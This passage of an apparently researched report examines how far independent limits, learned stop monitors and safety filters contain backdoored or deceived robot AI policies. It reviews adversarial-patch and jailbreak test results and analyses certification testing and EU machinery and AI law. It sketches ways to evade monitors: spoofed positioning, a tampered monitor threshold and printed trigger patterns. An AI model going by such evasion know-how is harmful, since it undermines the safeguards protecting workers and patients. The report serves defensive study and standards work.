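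The robot is half a metre from the edge of its permitted area, which ends just before the stairs, when the policy commands a speed of 1.2 metres a second. At that speed it would travel 0.24 metres before braking and 0.72 metres while braking, a total of 0.96 metres. The controller therefore allows at most 0.82 metres a second at this distance, and less as the robot gets closer, until it stops at the edge.

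| Limit | Driving at the stairs | Handing over the wrong tablets |
|---|---|---|
| Speed below 1.5 m/s | Permitted | Permitted |
| Distance from people | Permitted, since nobody is near | Slow approach permitted, since every hand-over needs one |
| Contact force | Permitted, since there is no contact | Permitted, since the box weighs 50 grams |
| Permitted area | **Blocked** | Permitted, since the bed is inside the area |

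Limits on a robot's movement would not stop it from delivering the wrong tablets to a patient, because it makes the same movements when it delivers the right ones. The same applies when it unlocks a door for the wrong visitor. A robot can also record a private conversation while standing still, so a protective stop would not prevent the recording.

Engineers can contain some of these harms by limiting something other than movement. A pharmacist could fill a locked drawer for each patient, and a conventional program could unlock it only after a scanner reads that patient's wristband. A shutter could cover the camera in patients' rooms. A corrupted policy can't override these controls if it has no access to them, but someone has to anticipate each harm.

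Other harms depend on context that is harder to reduce to a simple check. In GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, the roboticist George Pappas gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand. A control that distinguishes the two has to recognise a hand, which usually takes another learned model. That model can also be poisoned or deceived, so the control has the same weakness as the model it is meant to limit.

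### Robots that fall when they stop

The hospital robot can safely stand still, but a humanoid needs power to stay upright. MIT Technology Review describes how Digit, a 65-kilogram humanoid 1.8 metres tall, collapsed face first onto a concrete floor at a trade fair. Aaron Prather, who chaired a study group on humanoids at the engineering association IEEE, told the magazine that pressing the red button to cut the power doesn't work for such robots.

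An earlier version of Agility Robotics' humanoid robot Digit had a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit fell if the two lost contact, according to the company's *Built for the Real World*. Anyone who could jam the connection could presumably have made it fall. The company then put a safety controller on board and added a controlled stop before the power goes off, but it still keeps its robots behind barriers. Melonee Wise, its product chief at the time, said in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", meaning ones that could share a space with people. She added that mobile warehouse robots stay safe mainly by avoiding contact, whereas humanoids are mainly meant to touch things.

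ISO began work on ISO 25785-1 because its existing standards do not cover this problem. According to MTA's summary of the proposal, *ISO/NP 25785-1*, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, does not apply to industrial settings.

ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* will cover industrial robots that travel on the ground and need active control to stay balanced, whether they have legs or wheels. It will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover homes or hospitals. It also excludes robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. A planned second part will deal with integrating the robots into applications.

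Carole Franklin of the US trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea (2026) that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. The text had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, and a parallel project to adopt it as a European standard began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

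The published scope mentions neither cybersecurity nor AI. It covers foreseeable misuse without mentioning attacks, though a committee could read misuse as including some of them. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a parts supplier that belongs to the working group, says the requirements should leave room for advances in "AI-driven control systems". Federico Vicentini of Boston Dynamics, who chairs the group, told MIT Technology Review that the group wants to standardise the goal and leave the method to the designer. A separate ISO draft, *Humanoid robot datasets*, covers training data and includes security requirements.

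### When the stop is a learned model

Leaving the method open matters because some researchers now use learned models for the stop itself. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained stopping policy for Unitree's G1 humanoid, along with two trained models that estimate whether a stop will succeed. If both models have confidently predicted success for five control steps in a row, the robot tries to stop upright. Otherwise, its joints resist movement to slow its fall.

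In simulation, the stopping policy succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts that started from unfamiliar human movements. The success rate declined once the robot was moving at about 2 to 3 metres a second. In a separate simulated test, the two estimators wrongly approved 31 of 797 stops that ended in failure and rejected nearly 10% of the stops that would have worked. On a physical robot, the hardest of five movements ended in a fall in 28 of 30 attempts. The researchers inferred the falls from the estimators' readings because they had not recorded the robot's pose.

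In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a G1 humanoid take an object from a conveyor cart, carry it to another area and put it down. Their fixed stopping routine moves the robot into a standard standing pose regardless of its surroundings. Most unsafe stops happened because the upper body hit something on the way to that pose. A learned monitor therefore predicts at each moment whether a stop would be safe, and can trigger one before stopping becomes unsafe. On the physical robot, the monitor identified 94.1% of unsafe states but also classified 30% of safe ones as unsafe.

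Sun and colleagues argue that a stricter setting, which caught over 99% of unsafe states in simulation, meets safety integrity level 2, roughly equivalent to performance level d. That rating is too generous, because a score on a sample of test states cannot show how many dangerous failures to expect per hour.

Neither evaluation involves an attacker, who could exploit the limits of the stop without disabling it. A corrupted policy could make the humanoid run until the safety controller stops it. An intruder could also trigger the stop directly, as the flaw in Ghost Robotics' walking robot allowed. A separate limit on speed and posture would have to keep the robot in states from which it can still stop, which would rule out some of the agile movements makers advertise.

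### Experiments with safety filters

A safety filter is a form of run-time assurance that replaces an unsafe action with the closest safe one, so the robot can often continue its task (*Intervention-Robust VLA*, 2026).

Current policies produce many unsafe actions for such filters to catch, even when nobody has corrupted them. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked simulated runs for excessive contact, disturbed objects, unstable loads and collisions of the robot with itself. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, but 18–28% of their runs were unsafe. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

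*VLSA* (2025) tested a filter called AEGIS on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark with obstacles in the robot's way. It reports that the filter reduced collisions and raised task success, because a robot that hits an obstacle often fails at its task too. So the filter does not have to reduce performance, at least where collisions are the main danger.

*Intervention-Robust VLA* describes how a filter can reduce performance. When the filter pushes the arm aside, the policy may receive camera images unlike any in its training demonstrations and be unable to continue. The paper proposes recording more varied demonstrations. A company that adds a filter to a policy it bought may therefore have to retrain the policy, and would then need the checks on recordings that the filter seemed to make unnecessary.

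*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) compared filters trained for a single rule with one that accepts different rules in words, including rules about the order of steps. In tests on the same 50 scenes per task, both kinds reduced collisions compared with the unfiltered policy. Rules about order cover more than speed and space, so such filters might eventually prevent some of the harms that movement limits miss. However, such a filter is itself a learned model that interprets language and images.

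The danger in these tests came from clutter, moving obstacles and the policies' own mistakes. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), for instance, moved obstacles in a straight line for 1.5 seconds, at a speed chosen so that a competent filter should succeed, whereas an attacker would look for a speed at which it fails. The backdoor detectors TrustVLA and TMT did face deliberate attacks, but their tests measured detection and task success, which don't show whether the robot hit anyone.

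These results are therefore little evidence of how well a filter contains a backdoored policy. An attacker can aim for a filter's weak points, which ordinary mistakes reach only by chance. The lack of evidence fits the wider literature. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and fewer dealt with cybersecurity.

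### When the filter and the policy share a sensor

The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* takes its information from the policy's own attention, the part of the calculation that weighs different regions of the camera image. It therefore doesn't need a second vision system, but a backdoor that makes the policy ignore a hand might make the filter ignore it too.

A separate model that uses the same camera is only a partial improvement, since a printed pattern may deceive both. Better measurements can help. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, filters that received the true positions of obstacles from the simulator let the robot complete more tasks than camera-based filters did, with similar or fewer collisions. The camera-based filters still had high collision rates on two tasks, grabbing and wiping. No real robot receives true positions, but a laser scanner can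 measure distance without interpreting an image.

Limits on where a robot may go have a similar weakness. Feng and colleagues note that false GPS signals can corrupt a robot's estimate of its position, and that checks on the meaning of its commands would not detect this. If the hospital robot's policy and safety controller share the same indoor positioning system, an attacker who shifts the position estimate by two metres can send the robot down the stairs while the system still places it well inside its permitted area. A downward-facing sensor that detects the edge of the top step would still stop it.

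Two monitors are no safer than one against this kind of attack if they share an input. Long and colleagues' estimators both rely on the robot's joint sensors and its measurements of tilt and rotation. Requiring the estimators to agree reduces errors by either one, but a falsified tilt reading would mislead both of them and the stopping policy.

### Changing the limits

An attacker may also target the limits themselves. Liu and colleagues treat this as a separate point of entry, where the attacker directly manipulates trajectories, motor commands or the logic that stops the robot. They find that research on defences focuses especially on checking actions while the robot runs, with comparatively little on the software and networks that connect the robot's parts. Even an excellent filter can't stop an intruder who can send commands to the motors without passing through it.

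An intruder could weaken Sun and colleagues' monitor by changing one number, the threshold with which it compares its estimate. In simulation, the monitor caught 99.4% of unsafe states with the threshold at 0.47 and 81.5% with it at 0.57. This increase would let through about thirty times as many unsafe states. False alarms would also drop from 38% of safe states to about 1%, so staff might conclude that an update had improved the robot.

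The strictest checks in the draft of EN 50742 apply only to safety functions, so they would not cover this threshold if the maker presented the monitor as a performance feature.

### When the model's condition still matters

The engineers who rely on independent limits are largely right when the harm is a physical movement. If the hospital robot's controller has its own edge sensor and protected settings, people can trust the robot to stop at the stairs without knowing whether the policy contains a backdoor.

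Their position is weaker for the tablets, the door and the recording. Where no simple control can prevent a harm, the maker has to keep the corruption out of the model, using the checks on data, suppliers and inputs that AI security specialists recommend. Those checks should also cover any learned part of the safety function. Agility says its next robot will detect people as a safety function, using an onboard NVIDIA computing platform. If that function uses a learned model, the images used to train it deserve at least as much scrutiny as those used to train the robot to carry boxes.

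Deciding which harms belong in which group requires a safety case, because nobody can tell from a table of speeds and forces that a hospital robot might hand over the wrong tablets, or that a humanoid might strike a worker while moving to its standard standing pose.

Makers and critics could settle many disputed cases by having testers replace the robot's learned policy with a hostile program. The program would receive the same sensor data and could send any command the policy could send. The limits would stay in place, and padded dummies would stand in for people. If the testers could not make the robot cause a particular harm, a poisoned recording or a deceptive sign would be unlikely to do so either, since it could only influence the same commands.

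The testers should then repeat the exercise with control of one sensor, and again with access to the robot's internal network. In the hospital example, they would probably fail at the stairs in the first round. In the second, they would succeed if the controller relied on the shared positioning system, which would show the maker that the edge sensor was needed. They would deliver the wrong tablets on the first attempt unless the drawers were locked.

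## Whether behaviour under attack can be tested well enough for certification

Replacing a robot's learned policy with a hostile program tests which harms the robot's limits can prevent, but not how easily an attacker could mislead the policy. AI security specialists want makers to show that a model withstands adversarial inputs, and a safety case needs evidence for any claim about behaviour under attack. Test results can support a certificate only if another assessor who repeated the tests would reach the same verdict.

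### What a run of clean trials proves

Suppose an assessor puts the warehouse arm through *n* independent trials and it does nothing dangerous in any of them. If the arm's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the assessor can rule out any rate for which that chance is below 5%. The highest remaining rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots, puts the upper bound on the rate of dangerous behaviour at 13.9% after 20 trials without any, and 5.8% after 50. After 300 such trials it is about 1%, so a robot arm that packs 1,000 boxes a day might still do something dangerous about ten times a day.

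Safety functions have to be far more reliable. By the same formula, showing performance level d by testing alone would take three million hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 arms, each working 6,000 hours a year, would reach that total in six months, but people would have to work beside unproven arms in the meantime.

Any failure during testing increases the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which studies how to certify a policy from its observed behaviour alone, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. By the same method, the assessor needs 77 runs if one of them fails and 105 if two do. If 4% of runs fail, the total is nearly 900. *CORE-RL* suggests adding runs only while a pass still looks possible. The assessor then has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because testing until the results meet the threshold would certify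 too many robots with failure rates above the limit.

The formula also assumes that one trial does not affect the next. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, notes that each job in a continuous run starts from whatever state the previous jobs left behind. Suppose the arm does its 300 jobs in ten runs of 30. If all the jobs in a run succeed or fail together, the assessor has only ten independent observations, and the bound is 26% instead of 1%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) explains that for claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of attempts, so 300 attempts with the same six boxes are weak evidence about a seventh.

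Scoring errors can be larger than the rate an assessor wants to measure. *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price* (2026) found that 5 of 200 scenarios in one simulator counted as successes after about 0.3 seconds, before the robot had meaningfully acted. A policy that did nothing would have scored 2.5%. A similar fault in a safety test could hide a failure rate of 1%.

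### Why the calculation fails against an attacker

Even a perfect set of random trials covers only the kinds of scenes the assessor sampled, whereas an attacker chooses the scene. Suppose the arm's policy makes it swing towards people whenever a certain pattern is in view, and only one ordinary scene in a million contains anything similar. The chance that 300 random trials include such a scene is 0.03%. The assessor would correctly report a failure rate below 1% in ordinary work, but someone who knew the pattern could print it and make the arm fail every time.

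More random trials would do little to solve this, because the assessor would need three million for a 95% chance of seeing the pattern at least once. Random testing estimates an average over many situations, while security depends on the worst situation an attacker can create.

For some models, researchers can prove that changes to an image below a certain size will not alter the output. But Liu, Guo and colleagues note that such proofs often cover one input and one prediction, while a robot's risk depends on its whole path, where small errors can add up.

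An assessor can instead hire skilled attackers and record whether they succeed. The result depends on the attackers' skill, time and access. Three hundred failed attempts by one team are not a random sample of possible attacks, since the team tries the ideas it already knows. The attackers should also know how the robot's defences work, which makes the test stricter than replaying attacks designed before those defences existed. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) includes such a test for a defence that combines camera images with the robot's sense of its own position.

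### From ISO standards to RoboJailBench

*RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a set of attack tests based partly on robot-safety standards. The tests cover jailbreaks, which are requests presented in a way that makes a model ignore its restrictions. A language model summarised ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 into candidate categories of harm. Experts then removed overly specific categories, merged overlapping ones and added others from accident reports, earlier research and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

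Six of the benchmark's 18 categories concern collisions, excessive force, unsafe motion and crushing, all familiar to machine-safety engineers. The other 12 include secret recording, theft, trespassing and discrimination, and limits on speed and force do little to prevent these. The benchmark therefore covers more kinds of harm than the ISO standards, but a good score is not evidence that a robot complies with them.

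Each test has an image and two instructions that suit it, one harmless and one harmful. The harmless one may ask the arm to slow down near a person, and the harmful one may ask it to move quickly near the person's face. Yeke and colleagues wrote five pairs of instructions for each category and created the scenes with an image generator. They also added 500 images from five existing datasets.

The security score is the share of harmful instructions that the model refuses, averaged over four known attack methods. The utility score is the share of harmless instructions it accepts. The benchmark combines the two scores in a harmonic mean, so a model that refuses everything gets zero.

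Yeke and colleagues tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model for robots, with and without two published defences. Without a defence, its security score ranged from about 40% to 83%, depending on the image dataset. Both defences helped overall, but neither was consistently better. An assessor might therefore pass or fail the same model depending on which dataset they chose.

The benchmark also scores defences by their average result, which hides the worst case, even though it defines a successful defence as one that works for every possible input. On the new images, the better defence raised the security score from 52.5% to 65%. But the most effective attack, which a real attacker would choose, still succeeded about 94% of the time, as often as before.

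A more basic limitation of RoboJailBench as a certification test is that the model only answers "okay" or "deny" to a still picture, and no robot moves. The BadRobot study showed that a verbal refusal is weak evidence of safe movement.

### From the simulator to a real robot

Tests in which a policy moves an arm give more direct evidence. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a small patterned object in view of two vision-language-action models, π0 and RDT. They ran 13 tasks in simulation and five of them on a real two-armed robot. The table compares average results for those five tasks, with the simulator in its uncluttered setting.

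| | π0, simulated | π0, real | RDT, simulated | RDT, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without the object | 75.8% | 60.2% | 58.0% | 43.2% |
| Tasks completed with the object | 37.2% | 28.4% | 26.6% | 17.6% |
| Loss in percentage points | 38.6 | 31.8 | 31.4 | 25.6 |
| Loss as a share of tasks otherwise completed | 51% | 53% | 54% | 59% |

Yang and colleagues compare the losses in task success in percentage points and conclude that 81–82% of the attack's effect carried over to the real robot. But the real robot also failed more often without the object. As a share of the tasks each robot could otherwise complete, the real robot's loss was slightly larger than the simulated one's. The simulator therefore seems to overstate the danger by the first measure and slightly understate it by the second. They do not report the number of real runs, so the small differences may be due to chance.

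Other attacks show no such steady relationship between simulated and physical results. *AttackVLA* tested a variant of π0 in simulation and, over 200 trials, on a physical arm. With one adversarial input, the model failed 24.75% of simulated tasks and 42.5% of physical ones. One backdoor worked in about 94% of simulated runs but only 20% of physical ones. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) suggests that some attacks weaken outside the simulator because a real robot smooths its path and its mechanics can partly compensate for a wrong decision. That paper's physical evidence comes from only three runs per task.

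The 42.5% in *AttackVLA* may also overstate the attack's effect, because the benchmark counts every failed task as a success for the attacker. On the same arm, a backdoored version of the model completed only 60% of tasks without its trigger. If the clean model did no better, most of the failures in the 42.5% would have happened without the attack.

*EnvTrap* (2026) tested OpenVLA and π0 on physical robots in scenes arranged so that carrying out the task would cause harm, and in matching scenes without the danger, with 60 trials per condition for each model. Harmful outcomes were more common in the dangerous scenes and almost absent in the matching ones, so general clumsiness is unlikely to explain the harm.

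Showing that a robot is vulnerable takes far fewer trials than showing that it is secure. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed pattern reduced a physical robot arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. The 95% confidence intervals on the first task do not overlap, at roughly 58–83% without the pattern and 6–24% with it. Fifty trials without a failure would have shown, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate for that pattern in those scenes was below 5.8%.

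Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend testing in three stages. The assessor starts with many simulated runs, then checks whether the attack still works through real sensors, and finally tests a real robot at low speed with soft targets and an independent emergency stop. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a way to combine matched simulated and real trials that can reduce the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter. There is no reduction if the simulated and real results are unrelated, and the mixed results in *AttackVLA* mean an assessor cannot assume they are closely related.

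### Pass marks, agreement and updates

None of these evaluations has a pass mark that a certifier could use. To set one, someone would have to decide how strong an attack a policy must withstand and which failures matter. Most of the physical studies count failed tasks, so leaving a box in the bin and hitting someone on the head would affect the score equally. The cross-sector draft standard prEN 18282 is unlikely to set a pass mark for a robot arm.

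Results from different laboratories would also have to agree. According to *Physical AI*, reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, reports that its ten runs per task leave a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%, and recommends at least 100 runs for conclusions about a single task. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that RoboArena, a comparison across seven institutions, ran thousands of trials but published neither confidence intervals nor the number of trials per policy.

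In attack tests, laboratories' results can also differ because their attackers differ in skill. A laboratory with better attackers will fail more robots than another that follows the same procedure. Before certificates could depend on such tests, several laboratories would need to test identical robots, with the same access and time, without seeing each other's results.

Updates are harder to deal with. If a laboratory ran 300 physical trials for every combination of the 18 RoboJailBench categories and four attacks, the 21,600 trials would take 30 days of continuous work at two minutes each. If the maker retrained the policy every month, each result would be out of date almost as soon as it was ready. *Physical AI* points out that even without retraining, changing how often the policy issues commands, or how many past observations it uses, alters the system under test. The laboratory could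 repeat only part of the test after a minor update, but it has no established way to tell which updates are minor.

### What laboratories already offer

LNE, France's national testing laboratory, offers the closest existing service, an evaluation of the performance and robustness of robots with AI. It can test the software alone in millions of simulated variations, surround a real robot with a projected environment, or put the robot through physical tasks at different temperatures. LNE also offers a security audit of the AI system, but its description doesn't specify a standard set of attacks or a pass mark. For agricultural robots, agrifoodTEF's *Performance evaluation of AI and robotics based on physical testing environments* says LNE's physical evaluation takes 3 to 12 months and ends in a test report.

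LNE also issues a *Certification of processes for AI*, which covers how a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI but sets no requirements for the AI function itself. Auditors return after 12 and 24 months, and the company renews the certificate after three years. Frequent model updates are not a problem for this certificate, because it covers the company's methods and not any one model. For the same reason, a buyer cannot learn from it whether a particular robot arm withstands an attack with a printed pattern.

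NVIDIA, which supplies computing platforms for robots, runs the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab. In June 2026 the lab became the first inspection programme for physical AI safety to be accredited by ANAB, a US accreditation body, according to ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026). ANAB's director, Doug Leonard, said that safety evaluations carry weight only if the organisations behind them can demonstrate competence and impartiality. The accreditation addresses both, but it does not determine which attacks a robot must survive. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* explains that inspectors review designs and evidence to check that a company has correctly integrated NVIDIA's own safety elements, but it describes no attack tests. Two Swiss certification companies, CertX and SGS, recognise the lab, as GGBA's *CertX and SGS join NVIDIA's robotics safety program*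 (2026) reports.

Other laboratories cover related subjects. In August 2025, UL Solutions opened a laboratory for commercial and service robots that focuses on hazards when people and robots interact (I-Connect007's *UL Solutions Opens First Commercial and Service Robot Testing Laboratory* (2025)). Fraunhofer IPA (2026), a German research institute, analyses humanoids for energy efficiency, cleanroom use and data security, among other things. SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* describes both a first benchmark in China for evaluating robots with AI and plans to expand testing and certification there.

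A centre in Shenzhen comes closer to testing the model. Longgang District Government's *Longgang opens 2 hubs to secure AI, robotics Industry* says the centre examines AI and robot products at the environment, model, system and application levels. The centre has found several serious vulnerabilities that could allow remote control, and China's national vulnerability database has recognised some of them. The announcement does not say whether any were in a learned policy.

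### Whether to require imperfect tests

The case for requiring attack tests now is that they can expose a weak robot with little effort. If a known printed pattern stops a robot arm from doing its job in most of 50 trials, a certifier can reject the arm without a perfect theory of robustness. Some developers try their defences only against convenient attacks, as the uneven results for backdoor detectors show, and tests by outsiders would correct for this. Even a modest requirement would give makers a reason to fix known weaknesses before selling a robot.

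Critics worry that if the test attacks are public, a maker can train the policy to withstand exactly those and leave it open to others. If the attacks are secret, the maker cannot easily check or dispute a failure, and other laboratories cannot repeat the test. Critics also worry that a warehouse may remove a barrier or place people closer to the arm because the robot is certified, which would make a successful attack more harmful than if nobody had tested the robot.

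A buyer could easily assume that a robot's software certification covers its resistance to adversarial inputs. The company behind the humanoid Mornine called it the first "certified in both hardware and software" under the EU framework, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). TÜV Rheinland, a German testing organisation, had certified the robot's machinery safety, its radio equipment, and its cybersecurity and data protection under EN 18031. The published description of these certificates does not mention resistance to adversarial inputs.

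The critics' argument is good against certificates that call a robot "secure", but weaker against testing itself. A certificate can be more precise, as American safe ratings are. A TL-30 label means that testers with specified tools failed to get through the safe's door in 30 minutes of working time, and nobody takes it as proof that the safe can't be opened. A certificate for the warehouse arm could list the hash of the tested weights, the cameras and loads used in the tests, how much access and time the attackers had, and the harms they tried to cause. It would lapse when the maker changed the weights, unless the laboratory repeated the tests. A regulator could use it to keep the weakest robots off the market, but should not accept it in place of an independent protective stop.

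## Whether AI requirements belong in AI law or in rules for machines

A laboratory can certify a robot only against written requirements, and lawmakers disagree about where the requirements for AI should go. A general AI law applies the same duties to a robot and to software that ranks job applicants. Machinery law treats a learned policy like any other part of a machine that can injure someone. A standard for one kind of robot can be more specific than either. The European Union planned to apply its AI law and its machinery law side by side, but changed that plan in July 2026. China is preparing a binding standard for humanoid robots.

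### Control systems under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), applies from 20 January 2027. Section 1.2.1 of its Annex III sets safety requirements for control systems, whether or not they use AI. Where the circumstances and risks make it appropriate, these systems must withstand outside influences, including reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazardous situation. Errors in their logic must not lead to hazardous situations.

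These general words may matter more for a robot's AI than anything the regulation says about machine learning. If someone holds a printed pattern up to the warehouse arm's camera to make the arm swing at a colleague, that is a malicious attempt from outside. So an authority could expect the maker to deal with adversarial inputs, although the section doesn't mention them. The maker could answer that the protective stop already deals with them, since the section is about hazardous situations and not wrong outputs.

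CENELEC intends EN 50742, its draft standard on corruption, to support section 1.2.1 as well as section 1.1.9, according to the European Commission's minutes of April 2026. The draft does not cover the deceived camera, so citing the standard would not settle that question. The Commission was also comparing about 670 older machinery standards with the new regulation and planned to attach restrictions to those that fall short, particularly on new requirements such as AI safety.

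Section 1.2.1 adds three duties for control systems with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic that can operate with some autonomy:

- The system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- If software provides a safety function, the machine must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year in case an authority asks for them.
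- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

The limit on tasks goes further than the draft of EN 50742 and could cover the arm that holds a kitchen knife out to a colleague. But its effect depends on how the maker defines the task. The arm has clearly gone beyond a task defined as "packing closed boxes", but the duty adds very little if the task is defined as "handling any object on request".

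### When a maker needs an outside assessor

Most makers of machinery may assess their own products. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions in two parts.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Annex I, Part A, which includes self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure a safety function | Always a notified body |
| Annex I, Part B, which includes certain saws and presses | The maker, if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
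| Other machinery, including ordinary industrial robots | The maker |

The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) counts the machine-learning entry among the regulation's main changes, but the entry's scope is narrow. The warehouse arm's policy does not ensure a safety function, so the arm's maker needs no notified body. The entry could apply if the arm used a camera model to detect people and trigger the protective stop. Even then, the notified body would have to examine only that model, not the policy that moves the arm.

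Certificates that notified bodies issued under the old Machinery Directive stay valid until they expire. The European Commission told its expert group that some products will also need a supplementary certificate, which can cover AI safety, cybersecurity or both. The maker would not need to have the whole machine examined again.

### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour. Most robot makers train a model, freeze its weights and install the same file on every machine. The model then changes only when the maker sends an update. If the term covers only models that keep learning in service, almost none of these robots fall under it.

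Pierrick Balaire of the testing company Intertek reads "self-evolving" broadly in an article on the site of Cristal Standards (2025). He argues that the risk comes from how a model acquires its behaviour, not when, since even a frozen neural network responds to new situations in ways nobody programmed. On his reading, the term would cover pretrained networks and models that developers trained by trial and error and then froze. Intertek sells assurance services for AI, so it would gain from this reading, and Balaire does not name the experts he relies on. *Self evolving behaviour in machinery*, a shorter Intertek notice, is more cautious and says only that systems with fixed parameters "may still be considered" self-evolving.

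The wording of the regulation fits the narrow view better. Its general principles require makers to assess hazards from the way a machine's behaviour is intended to evolve after sale, and section 1.2.1 mentions a machine's learning phase. A frozen model does not evolve after sale. But hardly any engineer would let a protective stop keep learning while people work beside it, so the narrow view would leave the machine-learning entry in Part A with almost nothing to cover, which lawmakers probably did not want.

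The purpose of the law does not decide the question either. When the European Commission proposed the regulation, it was concerned about whether makers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before a product goes on sale (*Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202*, 2021). A full assessment is plainly impossible for a model that will keep changing, and the experiments with backdoors suggest it may also be impossible for a frozen model with billions of weights.

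In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing a guide to the regulation, and one of the five subgroups working on it dealt with AI. At a meeting that month, the Commission confirmed that the guide would not be binding. The European Trade Union Institute (ETUI) wanted it to clarify whether seat belts are compulsory on mobile machinery, but member states warned that courts would follow the legal text, whatever the guide said. The same would apply to the meaning of "self-evolving". A maker that wants to sell a robot with a learned protective stop in 2027 would be wise to assume that it needs a notified body, because if it needs one and doesn't use one, it will not be allowed to sell the robot.

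### What Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed

The EU AI Act lists product laws in two sections of its Annex I. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly, alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, hardly any of them do, and the EU instead brings the requirements into the product's own law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The new arrangement works as follows:

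1. Since 27 July 2026, only a few articles of the AI Act apply to high-risk AI in machinery, mainly the rule that classifies it and the rules on testing in real conditions. Article 15, which names data poisoning and adversarial examples, is not among them.
2. The Commission must write delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation.
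3. The additions must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, records, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.
4. The European Parliament and the Council each have two months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this period by another two.
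5. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own duties for Section A products begin.
6. Until the EU has cited AI standards for machinery, a maker that follows the relevant harmonised standards under the AI Act gets a presumption of conformity with the Machinery Regulation's requirements for high-risk AI.

The presumption in the last step is of little use so far because the Commission has not yet written the requirements or cited prEN 18282, the draft standard on AI cybersecurity. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission also plans a separate request for standards on machinery with AI.

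Lawmakers gave the Commission less freedom for machinery than for aircraft. It must take the AI Act's requirements "into account" in new aircraft rules. For machinery, it has a deadline and must ensure that the new rules reflect those requirements and give a consistent level of protection.

### Which AI the new requirements will cover

AI in a machine counts as high-risk only if the product requires a third-party conformity assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself.

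The final text of the amendments settles how the two tests for a safety component fit together. AI counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, even if the provider describes its purpose as automation. A policy that swings a heavy robot arm near people could well meet this test. Its maker might argue that a failure of the policy would endanger nobody, because the independent protective stop removes the danger. If regulators accepted that argument, makers would have a good reason to install reliable limits, but no duty to check the training data.

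The condition on third-party assessment excludes far more robots. An ordinary industrial robot is not listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation, so its policy is not high-risk, however much damage it could do. The Commission can't correct this in its delegated acts, because it can add requirements only for AI that is already high-risk. The warehouse arm's policy may therefore be subject to no specific rule on poisoned data, even after August 2028. The same condition applied before the move to Section B, so the move did not cause this gap.

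A learned protective stop might change the answer, because a notified body would then have to assess part of the arm. A lawyer could argue that the whole arm now "requires" third-party assessment, which would make the policy high-risk because the stop that guards against it is learned. The argument that only the stop is affected is at least as good, since Part A limits the assessment to the embedded system that ensures the safety function.

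### A robot arm sold in March 2027

Suppose a company puts two versions of the warehouse arm on the EU market in March 2027. Both use the same frozen policy. One stops when a conventional laser scanner detects a person, and the other uses a trained camera model for the detection.

| Rule | Arm with a laser scanner | Arm with a learned stop |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation's general requirements, including protection against corruption | Apply | Apply |
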